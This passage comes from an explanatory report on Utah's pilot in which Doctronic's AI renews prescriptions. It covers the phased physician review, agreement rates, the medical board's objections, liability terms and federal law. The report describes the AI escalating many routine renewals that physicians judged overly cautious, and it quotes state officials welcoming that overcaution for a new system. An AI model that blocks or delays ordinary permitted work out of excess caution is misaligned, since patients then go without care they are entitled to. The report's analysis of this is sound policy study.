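| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the renewal has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In the first two phases, the reviewers assess whether the decision was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, and how well it checked interactions and symptoms. Phase Two also tracks how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human. In Phase Three, Doctronic also measures patient satisfaction and how long a renewal takes to reach the pharmacy after it is requested.

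Accounts of Phase Two differ. State officials have described a review of renewals soon after they go out. This fits the signed text, although the text sets no deadline. Pavelle has described a review of a 10% sample, which sounds more like Phase Three, so he may have been looking ahead or describing a later plan. Checking only 10% of 1,000 patients' renewals would leave 900 that no physician had reviewed. Even with a full review, a patient could take an unsuitable medicine for days before anyone noticed.

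Each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately before it can leave Phase One, which is the biggest change since the signing. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, a law firm's account of the launch, already describes the rule this way, so the change may have come early.

Applying the 250-prescription threshold to each medicine group, rather than to all groups combined, is a real improvement. If requests had spread evenly over the 192 medicines, the first 250 would have included only about seven for the blood-clotting group, and the AI could then have renewed apixaban without prior review. Seven cases would have been far too few because apixaban, which prevents strokes, can cause serious bleeding. If the groups are the nine in the formulary, Doctronic now needs at least 2,250 filled prescriptions to move all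 of them forward. Cardiovascular drugs will probably reach the threshold long before eye drops, so the pilot could be in two phases at once.

Even a review of 250 cases can miss a rare error. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one of every 500 renewals, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 250 reviewed cases would contain one.

The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a minimum rate for moving to the next phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that its clinical pilots usually require a numeric agreement rate. Doctronic's agreement either predates that practice or departs from it. The office also says in the FAQ that a move to Phase Two "still requires this office's approval," a step the agreement doesn't mention. The office may therefore apply its own threshold, but it hasn't published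 one for Doctronic.

The office's director can amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, so the state can tighten the rules without starting over. The state has also brought in outside checks of the data Doctronic reports and asked for clearer terms on liability, according to its slides for the medical board.

### Where the pilot stands

The pilot was in Phase One according to the last public reports, from spring 2026. Neither Utah nor Doctronic appears to have announced a move to Phase Two for any group of medicines.

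It is also unclear whether the office has extended the pilot. It had to decide before the 12 months ran out around October 24, 2026. On that date, its FAQ still listed Doctronic among the refill pilots, which suggests the state expected the service to continue.

If the office did extend the pilot, the pilot may be able to run longer than the original contract allowed. The signed agreement permits one extension of up to 12 months, but the FAQ mentions up to two extensions. The Utah Legislature amended the chapter on these agreements in 2026, which may explain the difference. With two full extensions, the pilot could run until October 2028.

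If the office did not extend the waiver, it has lapsed, and Doctronic's final report was due in late November. The company could probably still use its AI to prepare renewals for a doctor to approve, as in Phase One, but the doctor would have to follow the ordinary telehealth rules. The AI could not send renewals to pharmacies on its own.

### Legion Health and August AI

Utah has since allowed two more companies to test AI renewals. The first was Legion Health, which handles only psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes Legion's formulary as "narrowly tailored" and Doctronic's as broad. Legion's covers maintenance drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. Its AI may not renew antipsychotics or controlled substances, including benzodiazepines.

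Legion's agreement is stricter than Doctronic's. A physician reviews the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. For the next 1,000, reviewed afterwards, the rate must exceed 99%. The AI must hand over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. That can mean three working days, which is a long time for someone who is suicidal.

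Doctronic's formulary includes many of the same antidepressants as Legion's, among them sertraline, fluoxetine and escitalopram. Doctronic's signed agreement has only general rules on escalation and never mentions suicidal thoughts or mania. Its software may well screen for both, but only Legion's contract requires it.

August AI's refill pilot was one of three that Utah announced in October 2026. The other two go beyond renewals, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. Nolla Health's AI can diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription for a cream or gel, and Expect Fitness offers care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Two independent physicians must approve each of Nolla's early prescriptions, but Doctronic's agreement doesn't require a second reviewer. Vaidya notes that the new pilots could eventually provide care without human review,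 too.

Doctronic was first, but it no longer has the most ambitious permission in Utah. Its formulary of roughly 200 medicines is still at the top of the state's range, which starts at roughly 20.

### Attempts to expand to other states

Doctronic still offers AI renewals only in Utah. Its investor Tusk Ventures has campaigned for similar permission in seven other states, but none appears to have approved the service.

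A Utah waiver has no legal force in other states, so Doctronic needs separate permission from each one. Arizona and Texas have AI sandboxes through which Doctronic could apply. A state without a sandbox would probably have to change its prescribing law or find another way to suspend that law.

In early 2026, several states were discussing programs like Utah's while others were restricting AI in health care, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore. The firm expects Utah's results to influence what regulators elsewhere accept. A state copying the program would do better to start from Legion's agreement than from Doctronic's original one, because Legion's sets a pass mark for each of the first two phases.

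## What have the first results from Utah shown?

Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the pilot's first five months, according to data Utah published in May 2026. About three months after the service went live, the state said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. These results come from a small sample, and a doctor had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, which is closer supervision than Doctronic eventually wants.

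### What happened to the requests

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. It passed the other 28% to a physician for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work, TechTarget reported. Physicians then judged whether the AI had chosen correctly. If the first physician didn't approve a recommended renewal and asked for more information, a second physician reviewed that request. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

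Neither article gives the number of requests, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The state should have the number from Doctronic's monthly reports. The published percentages would give the following counts for 1,000 requests.

| | AI recommended renewal | AI passed the case to a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 720 | 280 |
| First physician agreed with the AI | 655 | 193 |
| First physician disagreed | 65 (wanted more information) | 87 (found the AI overly cautious) |

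The AI and the first physician therefore agreed on 848 of the 1,000 requests, or 85%.

The 65 renewals that the first physician held back weren't necessarily mistakes, because the physician wanted something more, such as a lab result, and might well have renewed the drug after seeing it. For the man on lisinopril, that could be a recent potassium test. But once the AI can send renewals directly to pharmacies, the patient could already have the medicine by the time a physician asks for the test.

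The percentages are also less precise than they look. If Utah's data covered 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would be roughly 86% to 94%. The interval for the 69% of escalations that physicians supported would be wider, from about 57% to 79%.

An overall rate can also hide low agreement on one type of medicine. Suppose 36 of the 720 recommended renewals were for drugs that affect blood clotting, and physicians agreed with only 60% of those. The overall agreement rate would be 1.5 percentage points lower than if they had agreed with 91%. Neither article breaks the results down by medicine, although Utah now decides separately for each group of medicines whether the AI may move on to the next phase.

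### Why 97% is too generous

Doctronic asked for a second opinion only on renewals that the first physician had held back. In the example, the second physician would have approved about 43 of the 65 disputed renewals, raising the total from 655 to 698, or 97% of 720. The second review could therefore raise the approval rate but not lower it, and the same would have been true of a third.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a second physician had reviewed all 720 renewals and was exactly as strict as the first. That physician would have approved 43 renewals that the first held back, and should have held back about 43 that the first approved. Both physicians would then have approved the same 612 renewals, or 85%.

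So both physicians would have supported the AI's recommendations in 85% of cases, one particular physician in 91%, and at least one of the two in 97%. The 91% figure is the fairest because it reflects one doctor's opinion of every case, and an ordinary renewal needs only one doctor's approval.

Doctronic's early results would not clearly meet the state's standards for newer pilots, although the pilots may calculate agreement rates differently. Doctronic would miss the 98% mark in Legion Health's agreement by any of these measures. For newer pilots that let an AI start a treatment, such as Nolla Health's acne service, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% before physicians can stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. Doctronic would meet that requirement only if the 97% figure were used rather than the 91% figure.

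In its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah makes a more favorable comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is plausible, because in the estimate above the two physicians would agree on 88% of the recommended renewals, counting the 22 that both held back. But the published figures can't confirm it, because they include second opinions only on disputed cases, where the two physicians usually disagreed. Doctronic could test the claim by sending a random sample of approved renewals to a second physician, much as the K Health researchers did with their matching cases.

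Even that would miss some kinds of error, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention his daily ibuprofen, the physician would see nothing wrong, and the case would count as agreement in all three figures.

### How cautious should the AI be?

Physicians thought that 31% of the AI's escalations were overly cautious, or 87 in the example. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, also told Perrone that the AI often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. His office wrote in the May data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, TechTarget reported. The office added that reducing overcaution could eventually improve access to care, but that it was in no hurry to do so.

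Needless escalation is the right kind of error for a new system to make, because it takes some of the patient's time and a few minutes of a doctor's, while a bad renewal can put someone in the hospital. But an AI that escalated every request would be safe and useless, so the escalation rate has to come down at some point for the program to be worth running.

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If Doctronic could remove only the 87 needless escalations, the AI would recommend 807 renewals out of 1,000 instead of 720. But with looser rules, the AI would probably also recommend renewals in some of the 193 cases that physicians agreed needed a human. If it did so in one in ten of those cases, it would add another 19 questionable renewals, nearly as many as the 22 that both physicians held back in the example.

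The office says in its FAQ that it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's costs, since the company provides the physicians who handle escalated cases and would need less of their time if there were fewer. Each adjustment also makes the May figures less relevant, because they describe the system before the change. A version that escalates less would need its own count of disagreements, preferably while doctors still review each renewal in advance.

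### What the lack of serious incidents shows

The state's fullest public statement on safety predates the May data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote it about three months after the service went live. By then, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also analyzed the cases in which the AI and the company's physicians disagreed. Using a published framework for rating medical risk, it rated these cases "no risk," "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk."

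The statement doesn't name the framework or give the number of cases at each level. Doctronic also rated the disagreements itself, so it had an interest in finding them minor. The ratings are still more informative about the AI than the absence of incidents is. In Phase One, a physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached the patient, so the absence of incidents is partly due to the physicians. The ratings are meant to assess what might have happened if nobody had stepped in.

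A clean record over a few hundred prescriptions can rule out only fairly common harm. Suppose Doctronic filled 250 prescriptions, the number required for each group of medicines, and none caused serious harm. By the same calculation as for the 500 urgent-care visits, a true rate of harm above about 1.2%, or 1 in 84, would be unlikely. A rate of 1 in 200, which would be alarming for a routine service, would still be quite possible.

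Utah would need about 3,000 prescriptions without harm to rule out a harm rate above 0.1% in the same way. If all nine groups of medicines reached 250 prescriptions without harm, the total of 2,250 would lower the overall limit to about 0.13%. The limit for any single group would still be 1.2%, which matters because blood thinners are much more dangerous than eye drops.

These calculations assume that each prescription is a separate test. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts," with many people renewing a second or third medicine almost immediately. He gave no numbers, but 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 patients. Ten renewals for one healthy person are weaker evidence of safety than one renewal each for ten people.

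The calculations also assume that someone would notice and report any harm. Some harm takes time to appear, and a patient who received a 90-day supply in the third month had barely started it when the state published its statement. A patient with failing kidneys may see his own doctor or go to an emergency room without telling Doctronic.

Ordinary renewals sometimes cause harm too, so a harm rate for Doctronic would be much more informative if compared with the rate for similar patients whose own clinics renewed their prescriptions. Utah doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

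An outside security test found potential weaknesses when people deliberately misuse the system, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

### Whether patients benefit

When Utah announced the program, it planned to judge success by much more than safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. Most of the outcomes it planned to use still have no published figures.

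| Outcome Utah planned to judge | Evidence made public so far |
|---|---|
| Timely refills and adherence | No figures |
| Patient access and satisfaction | Anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages |
| Safety | No serious incidents reported, and mild risk ratings for disagreements |
| Workflow efficiency | Some pharmacists find the service convenient when a prescription needs reauthorization |
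| Cost | No figures |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that it has no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It has heard that patients like getting immediate feedback and that the AI sometimes takes a more thorough medical history. These accounts are encouraging, but people who like a new service may be more likely to write in about it.

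Adherence matters most, since preventing missed doses was Doctronic's main argument for the program. The company could use its Surescripts checks to measure how many days patients went without their medicine before and after they started using Doctronic. But many people will come to the service just after running out, when their record is at its worst, and some would have found another way to renew. Utah would need to compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients who didn't use the AI.

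The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) calls each of its AI agreements "a controlled test," but it means a test of safety and oversight. The signed agreement with Doctronic doesn't provide for a comparison group, so Utah could find that patients took their medicine regularly and still not know whether the AI made any difference.

Cost and access are also hard to judge. Doctors review every request in Phase One, so the results don't yet show how much work the program would save. If the AI kept recommending renewal for 72% of requests and doctors no longer approved those in advance, they would handle 280 of every 1,000 requests, plus any checks the state still required afterwards. To judge access, the state would need to know where patients live and whether they have a regular doctor. A renewal is worth more to someone in a rural county who can't get an appointment for weeks than to someone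 who prefers a chatbot to calling the clinic.

### The independent review and later reports

The physicians who reviewed the AI's decisions worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to keep the program going. That could have biased their judgments, although they disagreed with the AI fairly often. The state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

In its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah lists both a third-party evaluation and third-party validation of the data that Doctronic reports. Validation might confirm that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. To find out whether the physicians were right to agree, outside doctors would have to read the cases themselves, ideally without knowing what the AI or the first physician had decided. The state doesn't specify in the slides whether the evaluation involves this kind of review or a check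 of the reported data.

Neither the state nor the evaluators appear to have published any findings. The office says in its FAQ that it verifies key figures from every company in the program "rather than accepting them," starting with safety, but it doesn't give the results of those checks for Doctronic.

Utah has since expanded its use of outside reviewers. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced outside evaluators along with new health pilots in October 2026. According to the FAQ, third-party evaluators will vet new proposals. Doctronic's pilot was already running by then, so it is unclear whether they will review it too. Bruce reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the state's AI program. Their records could help with the missing comparison,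 because they can show test results and hospital admissions that Doctronic may never hear about.

The May data still appear to be the latest published count of the AI's decisions. Doctronic told Perrone that it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026, but it does not seem to have published any. The office's annual public report to the legislature, which covers its findings and current agreements, was due before November 30.

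## What do doctors, lawyers and regulators object to, and what are the answers?

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's renewals, and the state refused the next day. By June, critics had still gotten some of what they wanted: the state had proposed stricter rules for several drugs, and Doctronic had removed a clause from its terms of service that ruled out malpractice claims. The dispute over federal law is no closer to being resolved.

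### Is a renewal a medical decision?

In its April 20 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to handing renewals to an AI because "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making." A doctor may need to adjust the dose, or may notice a side effect, a new drug interaction or a medicine that no longer works. The board warned that if nobody checks, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

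Eight of the board's nine physicians and all three of its physician assistants signed the letter, but its two public members did not. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* wrongly describes all 14 members as physicians. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told Perrone that patients' health has often changed when he sees them after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

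State officials replied on April 21 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They didn't dispute that a renewal needs an assessment, but said the AI has to make one in every phase, covering side effects, interactions, allergies and whether the drug still works. They also saw no reason to suspend the program while a physician still reviewed every decision.

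That is a good argument for continuing Phase One, but it doesn't settle whether Phase Two would be safe, since patients could then receive the medicine before a doctor looks at the case. The board described how renewals should be done, but in practice clinicians often renew without contacting the patient. The AI may well ask the man on lisinopril more questions than his own clinic would. But his own doctor could lower the dose on the spot, while the AI can only pass the case to someone else.

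Doctors don't all agree with the board. N. Lance Downing, who practices and teaches at Stanford, said AI renewal is not "necessarily a risky or even impressive task" in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). He worried more that AI would become the default for people on Medicaid while wealthier patients keep seeing a doctor in person. The same article quotes the Utah Academy of Family Physicians, which had "significant concerns" about a program without enough human involvement.

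Doctronic's founders argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk," because people go without medicine when they can't get a timely renewal. They again cite the 125,000 deaths a year from non-adherence, but delayed renewals account for an unknown share of those deaths. To support this argument, Doctronic would have to show that its renewals prevent more harm than they cause, and Utah has no figures on that yet.

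### Whom did the state consult?

The board also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the service went live. Smith told Perrone that the message to members was essentially "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it."

The Utah Department of Commerce answered that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that it had adopted a number of the many changes they suggested. The medical licensing board only advises the state, so the state could lawfully decline its request. But consulting individual doctors is different from consulting that board. According to Perrone, the five members of the board that oversees the program are AI specialists, and none is a doctor.

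The officials also objected to the board's procedure, saying in a footnote that Utah's open meetings law allows such letters to come only out of public meetings. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, attended the Utah Medical Board's March 19 meeting, according to its minutes, and the members wrote their letter a month later. The officials may be right about the law, but that doesn't affect whether the members were right about renewals.

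Each side has also questioned the other's financial motives. The board wrote that financial motives had overridden the duty to protect patients, and the state replied that it has no interest in any company's profits. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, told Perrone that the resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors earn money from visits that AI could replace, and Doctronic earns money by replacing those visits, so both sides' motives are weak evidence about the safety of renewing apixaban.

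When it refused, the state also asked the board to review the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could help. The board held a special meeting on AI on June 18, and the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a wide range of views. James Sutton, a physician assistant who had signed the letter, said the effort had started with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this." A representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said that its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician and doesn't yet cover AI that works on its own.

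Members discussed a working group with the AI office, and staff asked for volunteers. The group would review what a proposed AI would be allowed to do, examine the evidence on its competence and supervision, and make recommendations to the board, according to the State of Utah's slides *AI in Clinical Medicine*. That would give doctors a say in new proposals, which the board never had with Doctronic's. But the group would have no veto, because the board it advises is itself only advisory.

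Groups outside Utah also supported the letter. In May, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) backed the call for a suspension. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. A joint letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards, published by Public Citizen (2026) in July, warned that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous."

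### What does a dispensing record leave out?

Doctronic uses Surescripts to check which medicines a patient has received, but it doesn't need the patient's full medical file to renew a prescription. In a May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether it should.

The office acknowledged that an electronic health record (EHR) can show test results, blood pressure readings and allergies. It can also contain diagnoses that a patient might not mention, such as bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant, or a recent pregnancy in someone whose medicine can harm a fetus. Suppose the man on lisinopril fainted last month, and a hospital doctor told him to stop the drug. The hospital's notes would record that, but the dispensing record could still show an active prescription, so Doctronic would find out only if he told the AI.

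Doctronic also doesn't alert the patient's own doctor to a renewal, Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive. It leaves that to the patient, but it reports the renewal to Surescripts, where other providers can find it.

The office then compared Doctronic with ordinary practice. By 2021, 96% of general hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified electronic health record systems, but these systems often don't share information. Emergency and urgent-care clinicians may rely on Surescripts or on the patient's memory. In primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, though the office admits good national data on this are scarce. Telehealth doctors renew long-term medicines for patients whose earlier records they can't see. In Utah, a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days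 or the quantity last dispensed.

These comparisons show that incomplete information is common, but some are weak. An emergency refill is meant to cover a short gap, while Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days more than once. A covering clinician who approves a request too quickly can usually still open the clinic's file if something looks odd.

The office itself conceded much of this, writing that the comparison with other settings "is not a complete defense of the Doctronic model." Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient personally. Past records matter most in long-term illness, because the prescriber has to judge whether the drug still suits a patient whose kidneys, blood pressure or mood may have changed.

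It considered three options:

- **Option A** would let the AI renew only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's EHR, or if the patient agreed to a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician on the first or second use of the service.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one of those steps, but let the patient refuse and still get the renewal. Doctronic would record the reason for the refusal.
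- **Option C** would leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended Option B. Its main worry about Option A was that patients might lose access. Estimates of the share of American adults without a primary care provider range from about 10% to 25%, and the figure for Utah is 22%. But under Option A, these people could still have used the free visit. Only the much smaller group with no retrievable record who also refused the visit would have lost access.

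The office also argued that A would add little safety because the formulary already excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring." This seems inconsistent with the formulary, which lets the AI renew metformin and atorvastatin, a statin. In the same memorandum, the office gives metformin and statins as examples of drugs for which recent blood tests are relevant. The office's other argument is that physicians review every renewal, but they do so only during Phase One.

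Its last reason was that the pilot would produce useful data, including on why patients don't share their records. That is a fair reason to run an experiment, but Option A would also have produced data, from patients whose renewals were based on better information. Option B makes most sense as a compromise for Phase One, and the state should reconsider it before doctors stop approving renewals in advance.

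### Tighter rules for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone

In the same memorandum, the office responded to public comments about particular drugs from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. Besides removing flecainide, it proposed that Doctronic document the following safeguards.

| Medicines | Before the AI renews | Later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Questions about bleeding, signs of a brain hemorrhage, new painkillers such as ibuprofen or aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" goes to a physician. Current lab results must be on file. | First supply limited to 30 days, physician visit at about day 90 with a kidney test, then a physician's review twice a year |
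| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No renewal of short courses that taper off | For long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months, to check blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | A basic metabolic panel (a blood test of kidney function and salts) on file within 30 days of the first refill | Physician visit at day 90 to check blood pressure and salts |

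The blood-thinner rules address Smith's example. The AI would have to ask about black stools, which a bleeding ulcer can cause, and pass the case on if the patient reported them. The questions would not catch an ulcer that has caused no symptoms, which is one reason for the physician visits.

The proposals also make the service less convenient. A patient on apixaban would need lab results and a visit within three months, which are hard to arrange without a regular doctor. The requirement seems right for a drug that can cause serious bleeding, but it weakens the case for having such drugs on the list at all, because doctors would end up doing much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

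Public sources show only part of what Doctronic has adopted from this. Flecainide is off the list. In slides for the board in June, the State of Utah listed "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" and a "clarification of process on certain drugs" among its changes to the pilot. The first probably refers to Option B and the second to the safeguards in the table, but the slides don't specify the drugs or the rules.

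Doctronic's current terms of service are consistent with the proposals but don't show that the company adopted them. They make renewals subject to any lab tests or visits that accepted standards of care require, but don't mention apixaban, prednisone or chlorthalidone. They describe how Doctronic retrieves outside medical records for video visits, but not for Utah renewals. Neither the state nor the company appears to have published the final protocols, so it's unclear whether the AI now renews apixaban without recent lab results.

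### Who is liable when a renewal goes wrong?

In the terms of service that Utah reviewed in the spring, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor-patient relationship. The terms capped damages at $200 or six months of the user's fees, whichever was greater. At $4 for a 90-day renewal, six months of fees come to $8, so a patient who had a stroke after a bad renewal could have claimed at most $200.

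Doctronic was meanwhile telling patients, on its page about the Utah program, that it carries malpractice insurance. It has described the policy as the first of its kind for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Malpractice insurance pays what the policyholder owes. If the terms had held up in court, the company would have owed almost nothing, and the policy would have been worth very little to patients.

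Two other clauses fit the program just as badly. One concerned having a primary care doctor. The other told users not to rely on the software's output without a physician's prompt review, so from Phase Two on, a patient could have violated it by taking the renewed medicine as intended.

In the May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, stop denying that a doctor-patient relationship exists for renewals, and lift the damages cap for renewals. The office reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of judgment that exposes any doctor to malpractice claims. Doctronic had made these changes by June, and they remain in its current terms.

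| | Terms the state reviewed in spring 2026 | Current terms for Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Company "cannot be held liable" | Clause removed |
| Doctor-patient relationship | Denied | Exists between the patient and the named physician |
| Limit on the company's liability | $200 or six months of fees | Limits of the applicable insurance |
| Warnings not to rely on the AI | Applied to all services | Apply only to the free chat |

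This is a substantial improvement, and it happened because the state read the terms closely. It also answers one of the criticisms that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, made in March, when the old terms were still in force.

Doctronic has replaced the $200 cap with a limit that patients can't look up, because it doesn't publish how much its insurance covers. The terms refer to the company's "aggregate liability," which could matter if one software fault harmed many patients and they had to share one policy. A doctor's mistake usually harms one patient at a time, but a faulty guideline could affect everyone who takes the drug.

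Patients also give up their right to go to court over most claims unless they opt out in writing within 30 days. A private arbitrator decides those claims instead, and patients can't bring them as a group. In the memorandum, the office didn't ask Doctronic to change these terms.

The terms assign medical responsibility to the physician named on the prescription, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal." Each renewal counts as that physician's practice of medicine. A patient could sue a doctor for malpractice over a case the doctor never saw, even though the state has promised not to discipline doctors whose only role is to be named on the prescription. A court would have to decide whether to judge that doctor by the individual renewal or by the protocol behind it.

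Mello told Marketplace that judges haven't worked out whether the company behind an AI shares the prescriber's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet." The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, advises health care providers to examine their own exposure to liability because the question is unsettled. Doctronic's new terms make it easier for a patient to bring a claim, but the outcome would still be uncertain.

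### Independent evaluation and missed check-ups

Mello is one of the program's more sympathetic critics. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, she writes that it deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand." Many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little, and doctors aren't paid for renewing them by email. She expects access to care to get worse as rural clinicians become scarcer and people lose public coverage or insurance subsidies.

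Mello's main objection was that there was little data before launch on how well the system worked, and she saw no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own results. The state has since published data from the first five months and started a third-party evaluation, though no findings from that evaluation are public. The State of Utah's slides also list her as a member of its health care AI advisory group.

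Those steps can't make up for the lack of evidence at launch. Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania doctor who compared the waiver to a medical license, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first. "Mostly they're accepting the company's word on good faith," he said. A commentary from Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, calls for common standards of competence and for an AI's risks to be measured "before deployment, not discovered after harm occurs."

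Utah answers that Phase One serves this purpose, because doctors catch the AI's mistakes while the state collects data. This is partly right, since a pilot with full review can show how real patients will answer the AI's questions, which studies on old records can't. But Utah could have required both, starting with a test on past renewal requests with known outcomes. The only study Doctronic had published dealt with urgent care.

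Mello also worries that patients who renew through the AI could miss other care. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarizes her article, explains that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for check-ups. The man on lisinopril may see his doctor only because he needs his pills, and leave with an appointment for an overdue cancer screening. If the AI renews the pills, he has no reason to go and could miss the screening.

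Doctronic limits consecutive renewals, so a patient should eventually have to see a doctor. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that the software passes a case to a physician if the patient doesn't seem to be getting proper follow-up. He described the service as a way to cover gaps when the usual system is slow, not as a substitute for the patient's own doctor. However, a video visit can satisfy the limit, and a doctor can't take blood pressure or draw blood over video.

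How much preventive care the program displaces depends on who uses it. Patients who would otherwise have made an appointment could miss a check-up, but those whose clinics already renew by email, or who have no doctor to visit, lose nothing. If patients have to come in for renewals, some will put it off and run out of medicine. Utah could measure the effect on preventive care by comparing how often patients had check-ups before and after they started using Doctronic, but preventive visits weren't among the outcomes it announced at launch.

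### Does federal law allow AI renewals?

A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the program faces two unresolved federal questions. One is whether an AI can prescribe at all. Federal law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a House bill, introduced in January 2025, under which an AI could qualify as such a practitioner if the state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it.

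Utah went ahead without that bill. It argues, as it does when accused of licensing an AI, that the prescriber is the physician named on the renewal. Doctronic's new terms support this reading by treating each renewal as the physician's own act. Again, the argument is much stronger in Phase One than in Phase Two.

The other question is whether the software is a medical device, which the FDA would regulate. Doctronic's executives consider it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, by law professors Aaron and Robertson (2026), quotes a description of the AI's assessment as one that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow." That description helps the company persuade a state that the AI is thorough, but makes it harder to convince the FDA that the software doesn't make treatment decisions.

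Federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice themselves. Doctronic's renewal software comes closest to qualifying in Phase One, although it also deals directly with patients. From Phase Two on, no clinician would be able to review its advice before the pharmacy acted on it.

In the FDA's latest public statement on the question, a spokesperson avoided answering it, telling Perrone in July 2026 that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots and was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. Perrone reports that the agency plans a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said. A STAT newsletter had reported in March,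 however, that the company would meet with the agency.

The FDA's restraint lets Doctronic operate, but it is not a ruling that the service is legal. A later administration could be stricter, and by then the company might be renewing prescriptions in several states. Aaron, who teaches law at the University of Utah, told Perrone that companies may gain in the short term by letting the technology "go beyond the evidence," but risk losing public trust.

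Another uncertainty is a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to identify state AI rules that obstruct a national policy. The law firm Sheppard Mullin thinks Utah's pilot fits the order's pro-innovation aims, but that its reporting duties and other conditions could draw scrutiny if federal standards change. If the firm is right, the order puts the pilot's safeguards at greater risk than the waiver that allows it to run.

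Utah is considering a role for the FDA. In its June slides, the state asked the medical board to help assess four long-term ways to regulate medical AI. One is modeled on a doctor's career. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency," and the licensing division would then police the AI like any other professional. This would require the FDA to do much more than it has offered so far.

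## Do Doctronic's advertised claims match the record?

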